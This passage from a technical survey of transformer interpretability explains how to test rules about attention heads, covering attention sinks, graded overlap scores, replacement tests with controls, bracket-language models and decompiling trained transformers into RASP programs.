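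Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found this kind of competition in GPT-2-small. They studied features, which are recurring components of a head's output. One feature fits the rule that "com" attends back to "://", as in a web address. But if "twitter" also occurs in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. When they put one to four copies of such a distractor in front of a text, first-layer features became weaker with each copy. Their search looked for distractors that outscore the original key, so the attention maximum may also move in these cases. Weaker distractors would change the attention weights without changing the agreement rate.

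### Attention sinks

The most common reason for a good rule to score badly is an attention sink, usually the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first position in GPT-2-small received an average of 0.563 of the attention in the later layers, on texts of 40 tokens. BERT's separator token plays a similar role, receiving over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, where an even split would give it about 1/64. Clark and colleagues calculated that changing this attention would barely alter BERT's output.

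Suppose a row places 0.60 on the first token, 0.30 on the position the rule names and 0.05 on each of two others. The rule gets no credit because the maximum is on the first token, even though the rule correctly describes where most of the remaining attention goes. A common remedy is to exclude the sink, here the first token, from the candidates. Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's special tokens, and Voita and colleagues ignored the end-of-sentence symbol. In the example, once the first token is removed and the row is rescaled, the rule's position has a weight of 0.75 and becomes the maximum.

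Removing the sink causes a problem in rows where the head is inactive. If a row has 0.99 on the first token and 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003 elsewhere, the largest of the remaining weights is close to arbitrary, but the rule still has to predict it. Inactivity may also be part of the head's behaviour. In one BERT head, the direct objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. A good rule for this head should predict both when it attends to something other than the sink and which token it attends to, and it makes sense to score these two predictions separately.

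Another option is to weight attention by how much information each position supplies. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescales the row to sum to 1. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement from GPT-2-medium in which the first token's value vector was 19.4 times shorter than average. With that ratio, and equal lengths elsewhere, the first token's share in the 0.60 row falls to 7% and the share of the rule's position rises to 70%. The result no longer measures only where the head attends, because it includes part of the OV circuit, but it is probably closer to what people want to know.

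A rule for the sink itself has to specify whether it applies to the first position or to a particular token. GPT-2's sink depends on the position. The model adds a learned vector for each position number to the token's own vector. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first position the vector that belongs to the second, its average attention fell from 0.563 to 0.017, whereas erasing the vector of the token there left it at 0.561. They point out that models without the components responsible for GPT-2's sink still have sinks, so this result may not hold for other designs.

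Newer designs can weaken the sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite an experiment on a 15-billion-parameter model, where a gate that lets a head output nothing cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate didn't have this effect in their own models, which have about a million parameters. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an extra learned sink that heads can use instead of the first token. In some heads, this sink absorbed most of the resting attention, but in others that attention stayed on the first token. The `first_token` baseline is therefore still worth running on recent models, but its score will vary a lot between them.

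### Heads without a meaningful maximum

Some heads spread their attention so widely that the maximum means little. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT's lower layers that typically gave no single word more than 10% of their attention. The first layer of GPT-2-small contains a well-understood group of such heads.

The attention of a first-layer head splits approximately into two factors, one for position and one for content:

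$$A_{i,j} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{i,j}\, f_j}{\sum_{m \le i} \text{pos}_{i,m}\, f_m}.$$

The first factor, $\text{pos}_{i,j}$, is the head's positional kernel, the row the head would produce if every token in the text were the same. The second factor, $f_j$, depends on the token at position $j$ and somewhat on the token at the query position. Six of the 12 heads in this layer (heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have similar kernels, which decay roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens.

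If the weight is proportional to $e^{-n/50}$ for a token $n$ steps back, and all tokens have the same $f$, the current token gets 2.0% of the attention in a long text. The token ten steps back gets 1.6%, and the token 50 steps back gets 0.7%. A rule that correctly predicts the maximum therefore explains about a fiftieth of the head's attention. Small differences in $f$ can also move the maximum. A token with twice the usual $f$ gets more attention than the current token if it is at most 34 steps back. Heads 6 and 9 have very similar kernels, but head 6 favours keywords and head 9 treats tokens more evenly, so their maxima should often differ even though they attend to almost the same stretch of text.

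Together, these heads add something close to a weighted average of the last 50 or so tokens to the residual stream, with recent tokens counting most. The MLP that follows can use this average to detect what kind of text it is processing. One of its neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "colour" and "London" raise its activity, and "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron depends on many small weights, which no rule about a single position can describe. Friedman and colleagues found a related feature in head 10, which tends to be stronger when the word "games" occurs several times.

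A rule for such a head should predict the whole row. This is feasible because the denominator in the formula is an average of $f$ over many tokens, so individual tokens have little effect on it. If the tokens were independent, the denominator's variance would be the variance of $f$ times the sum of the squared kernel weights. For the kernel above, that sum is about 0.01, the same as for an even average over 100 tokens. The denominator therefore stays fairly stable for texts of a given kind, and a researcher can estimate it from a single sample text. It is least stable for heads 6 and 8, which respond to how many keywords the text contains.

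Other heads in the same layer have clear targets. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five tokens and help reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. For example, Kamoda and colleagues showed from the weights alone that "iens" in head 7 favours "sap", as in "sapiens". Heads 1 and 5 attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. Running the same single-position test on all 12 heads would give low scores for half of them, for reasons unrelated to how well people understand those heads.

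### Scores that use the whole row

The simplest graded alternative is attention mass, the total weight on the positions the rule names, averaged over query positions:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\;\sum_{j \in R(i)} A_{i,j}.$$

Most published scores for previous-token and induction heads are of this kind. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), for example, defines a head's previous-token score as the average weight from each token to the one before it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) still computes such scores for GPT-2, using 128 sequences, each with 100 random tokens repeated once. Three heads stood out as duplicate-token heads, but the previous-token and induction scores declined gradually from one head to the next, so any cut-off for those two classes is partly a matter of choice.

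Mass and agreement constrain each other only loosely. When a single-position rule misses the maximum, its position can hold at most half the weight, because some other position holds at least as much. An average mass of $m$ therefore guarantees an agreement rate of at least $2m - 1$. The induction heads of Fittschen and colleagues, with an average mass of 0.70, had their maximum on the predicted position in at least 40% of cases. The true figure is probably much higher, but the average mass alone doesn't establish that. Perfect agreement guarantees very little mass, as the heads with positional kernels illustrate.

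Mass grows with the size of the set, so a researcher should compare it with what the set would receive if attention were spread evenly. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses a related correction to measure attention to the constraints in a prompt. Its score is the share of constraint tokens in the smallest set of tokens that holds half of the head's attention, divided by their share of the whole text. If two of the four tokens in that set are constraint tokens, and one in ten tokens overall is, the score is 5.

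The other two common measures compare the head's row $A$ with a complete predicted row $P$. Intersection-over-union, or IoU, divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_j \min(A_j, P_j)}{\sum_j \max(A_j, P_j)}.$$

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rows. Hayes and colleagues use it to rank their programs, taking the sums over all rows of a pattern at once.

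The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, compares both rows with their average $M = (A + P)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j A_j \log_2\frac{A_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j}.$$

It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that don't overlap, so lower is better. The simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the two rows directly, but it becomes infinite if the rule gives zero weight to a position where the head gives any, which happens with nearly every single-position rule. Comparing each row with the average of the two avoids this.

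In the first section, the attention row for the closing square bracket in ([]) had weights of 0.06, 0.79, 0.11 and 0.04. The rule places all its weight on position 1. The smaller of the two weights at each position sum to 0.79, and the larger sum to 0.06 + 1 + 0.11 + 0.04 = 1.21, so the IoU is 0.65. The JSD is 0.11. Each row of the table lists the weight on the rule's position first.

| Row | Weights | Agreement | Mass | IoU | JSD |
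|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Closing bracket in ([]) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.06, 0.04 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Nearly even | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Sink takes the maximum | 0.30, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The last two rows fit almost equally well by every graded measure, but the agreement rate counts one as a success and the other as a failure. The three graded columns also put the rows in the same order, because when a rule places all its weight on one position, IoU and JSD both depend only on the mass $m$ there (IoU, for example, equals $m/(2-m)$). For such rules, the mass is enough, and it is the easiest of the three to explain.

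IoU and JSD become useful when the rule predicts a spread of weights. For example, a head's attention might decay as $0.7^n$ over the last four tokens while the rule predicts $0.3^n$. Rescaled to sum to 1, the head's row is 0.39, 0.28, 0.19, 0.14 and the rule's is 0.71, 0.21, 0.06, 0.02. The agreement rate is 100% and the mass on all four tokens is 1, even though the rule's decay is too steep. The error shows up in the IoU, which is 0.53, and the JSD, which is 0.10.

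In this example, the rule puts 31% of the weight in the wrong place. A single-position rule that misplaced the same 31% would have the same IoU of 0.53, but its JSD would be 0.18 instead of 0.10. JSD penalises a rule more for excluding a position entirely than for underestimating it, so it is a good choice when a rule implies that a head never reads from certain positions. It is also symmetric, which suits comparisons between two heads, neither of which is a prediction. Clark and colleagues used it to compare BERT's heads and found that those in the same layer tend to have similar patterns.

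IoU is easier to interpret. If a rule misplaces a share $t$ of the weight, the IoU is $(1-t)/(1+t)$. Hayes and colleagues report an average IoU of 69% for GPT-2, which means about 18% of the weight is misplaced, and 79% for Llama-3B, which means about 12%. For the six GPT-2 heads with broad kernels, an approximation that separates position from content typically misplaces about 5%, an IoU of roughly 90%, though by the agreement rate these heads would be among the least predictable in the model.

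Graded scores need baselines, just as the agreement rate does. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with a random token in each row, a random column for the whole pattern, and attention spread evenly across tokens. None of these baselines always picks the first token. The one-line program `first_token` would get an IoU of 0.39 on a head that places 0.563 of its attention there, the average in GPT-2's later layers. On a head that attends almost entirely to the first token, it would score close to 1. Hayes and colleagues suspect that their best-fitted heads are largely attention sinks, and they note that many of the high-scoring programs aren't particularly complex.

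## Putting the rule into the model

A rule can match a head's attention maximum at every position even if nothing later in the network uses that head's output. To find out whether the model relies on what the rule describes, a researcher has to run the replacement test, which means putting the rule's pattern into the model and seeing what happens to the predictions.

### Overwriting one head's pattern

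In a head's output at query position $i$, with value vectors $v_j$ and output matrix $W_O$, the test changes only the weights, from the head's own pattern $A$ to the rule's pattern $P$:

$$\sum_j A_{i,j}\,W_O v_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_j P_{i,j}\,W_O v_j.$$

1. Run the unmodified model on fresh text and record its predictions.
2. Run the rule on the same text and turn its choices into a pattern. For a single-position rule, each row has a 1 at the named position and 0 everywhere else.
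3. Run the model again. At the chosen head, discard the weights it computes and use the rule's pattern, but keep the value vectors and the output matrix.
4. Let the later layers run as usual. They compute their own attention from the altered residual stream, so an error in the rule can spread.
5. Compare the predictions from the two runs.

The crudest comparison is how often the most likely next token stays the same. A more sensitive one is the change in loss, where loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct token. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of the average loss. The KL divergence, $\sum p \ln(p/q)$, compares the whole original prediction $p$ with the new prediction $q$ and is positive whenever they differ, whether the new prediction is better or worse.

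We can try this on the closing square bracket in ([]), where the head put 0.79 of its weight on the round opening bracket and 0.11 on the square one. Suppose the model has to choose between a round closing bracket, which is correct, and a square one. Suppose also that each unit of weight on an opening bracket adds 3 to the model's score for the closing bracket of the same type, and that the other tokens add nothing.

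| Pattern | Weight on ( | Weight on [ | Probability of ) | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head's own | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Rule: last open bracket | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Uniform attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Head deleted | – | – | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Wrong rule: the partner | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 2.35 |

The rule does slightly better than the head it replaces because it removes the attention that leaked to the square bracket. This suggests that the rule is a good substitute for the head. The KL divergence is a better test of whether the rule describes the head, and it is small but not zero.

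In step 2, the choice of how much weight to give each position can decide the result. If a head puts 0.60 of its weight on an attention sink with a tiny value vector and 0.30 on the position the rule names, a pattern that puts all the weight on the named position more than triples what the head copies from it. The replacement may then make the model worse even though the rule names the right position. A fairer pattern would put 0.30 on the named position and the rest on the sink, but the researcher should set those numbers using separate text and treat them as part of the rule.

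### Patterns that ought to fail

A small change in output supports the rule only if a worse attention pattern would have caused a larger change. The last three rows of the table are the usual controls.

Deleting the head means setting its output to zero. If this does no harm, almost any rule would have passed. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the problems with deletion in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. A zero output may never occur in normal operation, so later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to the head's job. Mean ablation reduces this risk by substituting the head's average output over a dataset. Deletion can also understate a head's importance if another head does the same job. Deleting either one may do no harm even though deleting both is disastrous, so it makes sense to test suspected duplicates together.

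Uniform attention keeps the head but removes its selectivity. If the model works equally well with it, the head matters only as a source of the average value vector, and no claim about where it looks can explain its contribution. (In the bracket example, uniform attention and deletion give identical results only because the text contains one opening bracket of each type.)

Uniform attention is also much flatter than a single-position rule, so a rule might beat it merely by being sharp. A wrong rule of the same shape, such as the partner rule, controls for this because it also puts all its weight on one position, but a different one. This control is easy to beat, though, because misleading the model can be worse than giving it no information, as it is in the table. Hayes and colleagues also found wrong programs more harmful than deletion in language models. A rule should therefore beat both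 controls.

A rule that claims to compute something from the text has a further competitor in the head's own average pattern. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, averaged each head's pattern over many texts and used that same pattern for every input. They tested BERT and two related models, leaving the model's weights alone and training a small classifier on top for each task. Replacing every head this way lowered scores by 8% on average, and replacing half of them usually made little difference. For one of the models, RoBERTa-base, they also compared several other fixed patterns:

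| Pattern in every head | Named entities | Parts of speech | Sentiment | Grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attention | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| The head's average pattern | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Weight falling with distance | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Each token attends to itself | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Heads deleted | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

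Deleting every head lowers performance by only 0.06 on parts of speech, so it is hard to tell a good rule from a bad one on that task. Deletion does much more damage on grammatical acceptability, which makes that task better for comparing rules. On all four tasks, the average pattern recovers much of what deletion loses, without using any information about the current text. If an induction rule did no better than its head's average pattern, there would be no causal support for the token-matching part of the rule.

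The rest of the model has to stay fixed during the test. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce training compute by replacing the patterns of 25% of a small language model's heads with fixed averages partway through training, then continuing to train. This raised perplexity by about 0.7% when they made the change between 25% and 60% of the way through, but by 8.2% when they made it at the end. Continued training lets the other weights compensate. It also nearly erased the difference between good and bad patterns. When the change was made at the halfway point, patterns built from random numbers raised perplexity by about 0.77%, compared with 0.66% for the averages. Such a small difference is fine for saving compute, but it would make the method nearly useless for testing a hypothesis.

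Even without further training, replacing a head's attention pattern with an average one can have little effect on accuracy if a researcher picks suitable heads. Li and colleagues did this to the 10% of heads in Qwen3-4B whose patterns varied least between texts, and accuracy on five tasks fell by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

### When agreement and replacement come apart

| | Replacement is harmless | Replacement is harmful |
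|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | The rule captures what the model uses from the head's attention, if the controls do harm. If deletion is harmless too, the test supports only the match itself. | The rule finds the top position but misses something the model needs, such as the smaller weights or a few critical positions. |
| **Low agreement** | The rule is an adequate substitute on these inputs, but it doesn't describe where the head looks. | The rule has no support, at least for this head. |

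Attention sinks are the obvious reason a program could closely match a head that has no causal importance. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in TinyLlama with programs, starting with the best-matched ones, and this did no better than deleting the heads until about a quarter had been replaced. That result fits their suspicion that the best-matched heads are largely sinks. Redundancy is the other possible explanation, since each of these heads might have a backup.

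A rule that usually picks a head's most-attended key can still harm the model when it replaces the head's attention. This is likely when the maximum weight is small. In one example from the previous section, the rule's key was the maximum with only 0.12 of the weight, so replacing that row with a single 1 would discard 88% of what the head reads. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* used this kind of one-hot attention to simplify bracket models. A rule that is right at 98% of positions may also do harm if the 2% it misses are where the head affects the model's output most.

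A low-agreement rule can preserve behaviour if different positions contain the same information. Suppose a string starts with two round opening brackets, both still open, and the head attends to the second while the rule selects the first. If the value vectors encode only the bracket type, the head's output is the same either way, even though the agreement rate is 0. Such a rule would work as a replacement, but it would misdescribe what determines where the head attends, and it would probably fail on strings where the two open brackets have different types.

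### Bracket models with unreadable attention

That example depends on a coincidence between two tokens. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that bracket tasks allow far more freedom than this in the second layer of a two-layer transformer. They asked which attention patterns let such a model correctly predict the next bracket in Dyck languages with limited nesting depth. To keep the analysis manageable, they assumed that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth.

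Their main result is the balance condition. Write $s(q, x)$ for the score, before the softmax, that a query bracket $q$ gives to a key bracket $x$. For an opening bracket and its partner, the condition says that

$$s(q, \text{open}) - s(q, \text{close}) = s(q', \text{open}) - s(q', \text{close})$$

for any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that might do the reading. The opening bracket may get a higher score than its partner, or a lower one, but the gap has to be the same whoever is asking.

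A constant gap lets the model cancel out matched pairs, which no longer matter for prediction. If the gap is $g$, the opening bracket always gets $e^g$ times the weight of its partner. The value matrix can give the partner a vector that points the opposite way and is $e^g$ times as long. The two contributions then cancel for every query, so the sum includes only the brackets that are still open.

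Uniform attention meets the condition with a gap of 0. In the seven-bracket string ([]{()}, let the opening brackets have value vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in order, and let each closing bracket have the negative of its partner's vector. With equal weight on all eight positions, including the start symbol (whose vector is 0), the head's output at the final bracket is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}(a + b - b + c + d - d - c) = \tfrac{1}{8}a.$$

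Only the first round bracket is left, and it is the one still open. LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales vectors to a fixed length, removes the factor of 1/8, so the length of the string doesn't matter. One bracket earlier, the sum is $a + c$, and the MLP has to identify $c$ as the deeper bracket, which must close first. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with uniform attention can generate Dyck strings of any length in this way. Models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

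The proof that balance is *necessary* starts with a string that ends in a closing bracket while another bracket is still open, and repeatedly inserts the same matched pair into it. The correct next bracket stays the same. If each inserted pair left even a small residue in the head's output, the residues would add up and eventually outweigh everything else. After rescaling, the output would depend only on the inserted pair and the final bracket, not on which bracket was open. A model that is optimal at every length must therefore have a residue of exactly zero. For a model that is nearly optimal on strings of length $N$, the permitted residue shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

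The condition constrains only the gap within each pair. It doesn't constrain how much attention a pair gets relative to other pairs, which can differ from query to query, so a head that solves the task may have a pattern that looks nearly random. This requires a capable MLP. The proof uses one with six layers, whereas an ordinary transformer's MLP has two, so the theorem doesn't by itself establish that trained models vary their attention in this way.

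Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested at most four deep. Every model predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. Most second-layer attention patterns did not follow the last open bracket, the pattern Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported. The patterns also changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and how the model represented positions.

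To measure the variation, they summed the squared differences between two models' patterns on the string ]](((()))). Over 40 random starts, the average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. These averages are weaker evidence of variation than they seem, because the random patterns spread their weight thinly, which keeps squared differences small. Two perfectly sharp heads that agreed in every row but one would differ by 2. The displayed patterns are better evidence, since many of them plainly don't follow the open brackets. With one version of the fixed first layer, the average fell to 0.24, so the first layer's output may cause much of the variation.

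Unlike the attention patterns alone, the balance condition predicted accuracy on long strings. Models with larger violations of the condition tended to be less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for cases where putting balanced brackets in front of a string changed the model's predictions. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

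If a head attends to the last open bracket on thousands of fresh strings, the existence of other solutions doesn't refute that rule. The match is arguably more informative, because the model could have solved the task without it. But these results show that success on a bracket task is no reason to assume that some head follows the open brackets. A low score for that rule also doesn't mean that the model fails to track them, since the value vectors and the MLP may do the tracking instead.

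An attention pattern can also be easy to interpret but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained models to copy bracket strings, and some heads attended neatly to closing brackets. A rule describing that pattern would score well on such a head but explain nothing about copying, because the residual stream already carries each token to the output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

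In earlier work, Jain and Wallace (2019) replaced a model's attention weights to test whether they explained its predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* studied recurrent networks that read a text and then combine the words with a single attention layer. One network gave most attention to "waste" in a negative film review. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that produced essentially the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found similar results on many other texts and concluded that highlighting the attended words doesn't show why a model made its prediction.

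Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also argued that the alternative weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately on each text, without using the parameters that normally compute attention. The search therefore hadn't shown that any trained model would attend that way. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to attend differently while making the same predictions, they found alternatives that were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

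They then used attention weights from different models to guide a simple network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, and the adversarial weights gave 0.700. On hospital records about anaemia, the scores were 0.931 and 0.932, so the adversarial weights were just as useful there.

They also trained models with uniform attention and found that some tasks hardly needed learned attention. Telling hockey posts from baseball posts, for example, gave 0.942 with learned attention and 0.934 with uniform attention, so it isn't surprising that other weights work on such a task. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that researchers who don't know which explanations are plausible for a dataset can't tell from a large distance between two attention patterns whether the second is a genuine alternative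 or an artefact.

Jain and Wallace were right that unchanged output is weak evidence for any particular attention pattern, so the replacement test needs controls. The complaint about tailoring weights to each text applies much less to a coded rule, because the rule is fixed before the test and has to work on every input. But the rule's pattern also bypasses the model's own queries and keys, so a successful replacement doesn't establish that the model computes its choice the way the code does.

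### Testing the steps in between

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is an earlier formal test that doesn't need a hand-written attention pattern. The researcher states which differences between inputs shouldn't matter to a component, then replaces its activations with ones from inputs that differ only in those ways. For example, if a head's output at a closing bracket depends only on the type of the last open bracket, then its output from any other string whose last open bracket is the same type should work equally well. A large rise in loss after the swap counts against the hypothesis.

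Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that causal scrubbing judges a hypothesis by the model's final output, so it may miss errors in the intermediate steps. They treat an interpretation as a program with one step for each part of the model and propose four axioms for validating it. Checking the axioms requires a way to translate the model's activations into the program's symbols and back.

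| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program from the input up to a given step | The model's internal state at that point |
| Component equivalence | One step of the program, starting from the model's own state | The model's internal state after that step |
| Prefix replaceability | The program up to a given step, then the rest of the model | The model's final output |
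| Component replaceability | One step of the program inside the otherwise unchanged model | The model's final output |

Each axiom has an error rate, the share of inputs on which the match fails. An agreement rate checks equivalence, and the replacement test checks replaceability. The prefix versions matter because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong on 5% of inputs could, in the worst case, produce a wrong result on half of them. Someone who has tested rules for ten heads one at a time therefore still needs to replace all ten at once.

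Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The model has two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, and it correctly classified 99.76% of test formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables.

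In the first block, the second variable of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the variable before it, which suggests that the block assembles clauses. In the second block, 34 neurons in the MLP respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. The simpler description says that a neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list works. The other uses decision trees, which also allow for assignments that make a neuron less active. The error rates below are upper confidence limits:

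| Part of the model | Description | Internal state wrong | Final output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | List of clauses | under 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Neurons in the second block | Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons in the second block | Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The first block's description matched the internal state on every test formula, but substituting it into the model still changed 4.2% of the answers, partly because it leaves out attention to earlier clauses. For the second block, the description that predicted the neurons less accurately worked better as a replacement. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable", so it often doesn't matter if the description activates the wrong one. A researcher who ran only the replacement test would therefore have preferred the less accurate description.

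The replacement results also depended on how the researchers translated symbols back into activations. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2 when they substituted the program. Without this amplification, the share of changed answers rose from 1.3% to 24.9% for the decision trees, and from 0.3% to 13.5% for the simple lists. An attention rule's weight on its chosen position is the same kind of setting, and a replacement result is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports that weight.

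## Hand-written programs compared with small trained transformers

A transformer trained on one well-defined task is a convenient test case for attention rules because a person can write a complete program for the task and then check whether the trained model uses the same method. Weiss and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced RASP. They wrote programs for eight tasks, such as reversing a string, sorting it, counting how often each token occurs and checking brackets. They used the RASP compiler to calculate how many layers and heads each program needs, then trained four transformers of that size on each task. The four had different learning-rate settings and learned only from examples of correct output.

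The best transformer for each task got between 96.0% and 100% of the test outputs right, so the predicted sizes were large enough. To find out whether the models had learned the programs, Weiss and colleagues plotted the trained heads' attention beside the programs' selection matrices and compared the two by eye, without computing an agreement rate. They recorded a clear match for only one task, counting tokens in strings with a start symbol, and gave reversal as their example of a partial match.

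### Counting and reversing

In the counting task, the model has to output, at each position, how often that position's token occurs in the string. The program needs only one head, in which every position attends equally to the start symbol and to all copies of its own token. If the token occurs $c$ times, the start symbol gets $1/(c+1)$ of the attention, and the MLP can recover $c$ from this weight. In the string "aabbaabb", for example, each letter occurs four times, so the start symbol gets a fifth of the attention. The trained head showed the same attention pattern.

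Dropping the first token, the usual remedy for attention sinks, would lose the count here because that token's weight encodes it. The attention maximum is also of little use because five positions tie for it, so a rule for this head has to return a set of positions.

The program reverses a string in two steps. In a string of $n$ tokens, the output at position $i$ is the token at position $n-1-i$, so the program first has to compute the length. A first-layer head attends evenly to the whole string and averages a value that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, which gives $1/n$. A second-layer head then attends from position $i$ to position $n-1-i$. In "abcde", for example, position 1 attends to position 3.

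On the string that Weiss and colleagues display, the trained second-layer head matched the program perfectly. The first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program spreads attention evenly. A likely explanation is that the last position's number is $n-1$, which gives the length more directly than the program's average does. (These models have no causal mask, so every position can attend to the end of the string.) A single verdict on the whole program would hide that it was right about what the second head does, probably right about what the first head is for, and wrong about where the first head attends.

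### A sorter that used another method

The sorting program also has two layers. In the first, each token counts how many tokens are smaller than itself, which gives its place in the sorted string. In the second, each place fetches the token that belongs there. If trained models needed this method, they should fail with only one layer. Weiss and colleagues trained smaller models to check, and their average test accuracies were:

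| Task | Program's size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| For each token, count the distinct tokens that are equally frequent | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| List the distinct tokens by frequency | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% |
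| Sort | 99.8% | **99.0%** | **99.9%** |

Performance on reversal collapsed with only one layer, which fits the program, but performance on sorting hardly changed. The one-layer sorters had fairly uniform attention, and Weiss and colleagues think they exploited the limited alphabet of 100 tokens. Uniform attention gives every position the count of each token, and the position can work out its own output from these counts. For example, if a string contains one a, one b and two c's, the third place in the sorted output must hold a c. The hand-written program can sort strings over an alphabet of any size, but the training data did not require this.

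A correct program and an accurate model can therefore use entirely different methods. The bracket models are also hard to interpret from accuracy alone, because removing a layer lowered their accuracy by only a few percentage points.

In a separate experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on sorting and on the two frequency tasks in the second and third rows of the table, adding a penalty for any difference between a head's attention and the program's selection matrix. All three models reached at least 99% accuracy, with attention patterns that resembled the programs'. This establishes that a transformer can learn the programs, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training finds them, because the penalty directly pushed the models toward those patterns.

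On the task of listing tokens by frequency, the model with supervised attention reached 99.9%, while the best ordinary model reached 96.0%. This suggests that ordinary training missed a good solution, although the supervised model also trained for 250 passes through the data instead of 100.

### Extracting the program from the model

When a hand-written program doesn't match, as with the one-layer sorter, the researcher still has to work out what the model does instead. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction and extracted programs from trained models. Their method has four steps:

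1. **Translate the model into a program.** The target language is D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a version of RASP that keeps softmax attention. A vector entering the first layer is the sum of a token part and a position part, so a head's score for a query and a key splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a line of code with a table of scores. Later layers receive more parts, so the number of lines grows very quickly.
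2. **Prune it.** The researchers train a gate on every connection, with one penalty for keeping the gate open and another for changing the model's predictions. Constants replace the connections whose gates close.
3. **Simplify the MLPs.** They try to split each MLP into functions of a single input, then replace these with simple functions from a library, such as "keep only the largest entry".
4. **Simplify the score tables.** Where possible, they replace a table with a library rule such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query".

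The translation in step 1 is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace LayerNorm, the step that rescales vectors. This replacement is learned during pruning, and the method fails if it changes the model's behaviour too much.

Huang and colleagues judge a program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs for which the program and the model make the same prediction at *every* scored position. They require at least 90%. If errors are independent, reaching 90% on 50-token outputs requires agreeing on about 99.8% of tokens. Match accuracy tests the program as a replacement for the whole model, so it doesn't measure how well any one line predicts a head's attention.

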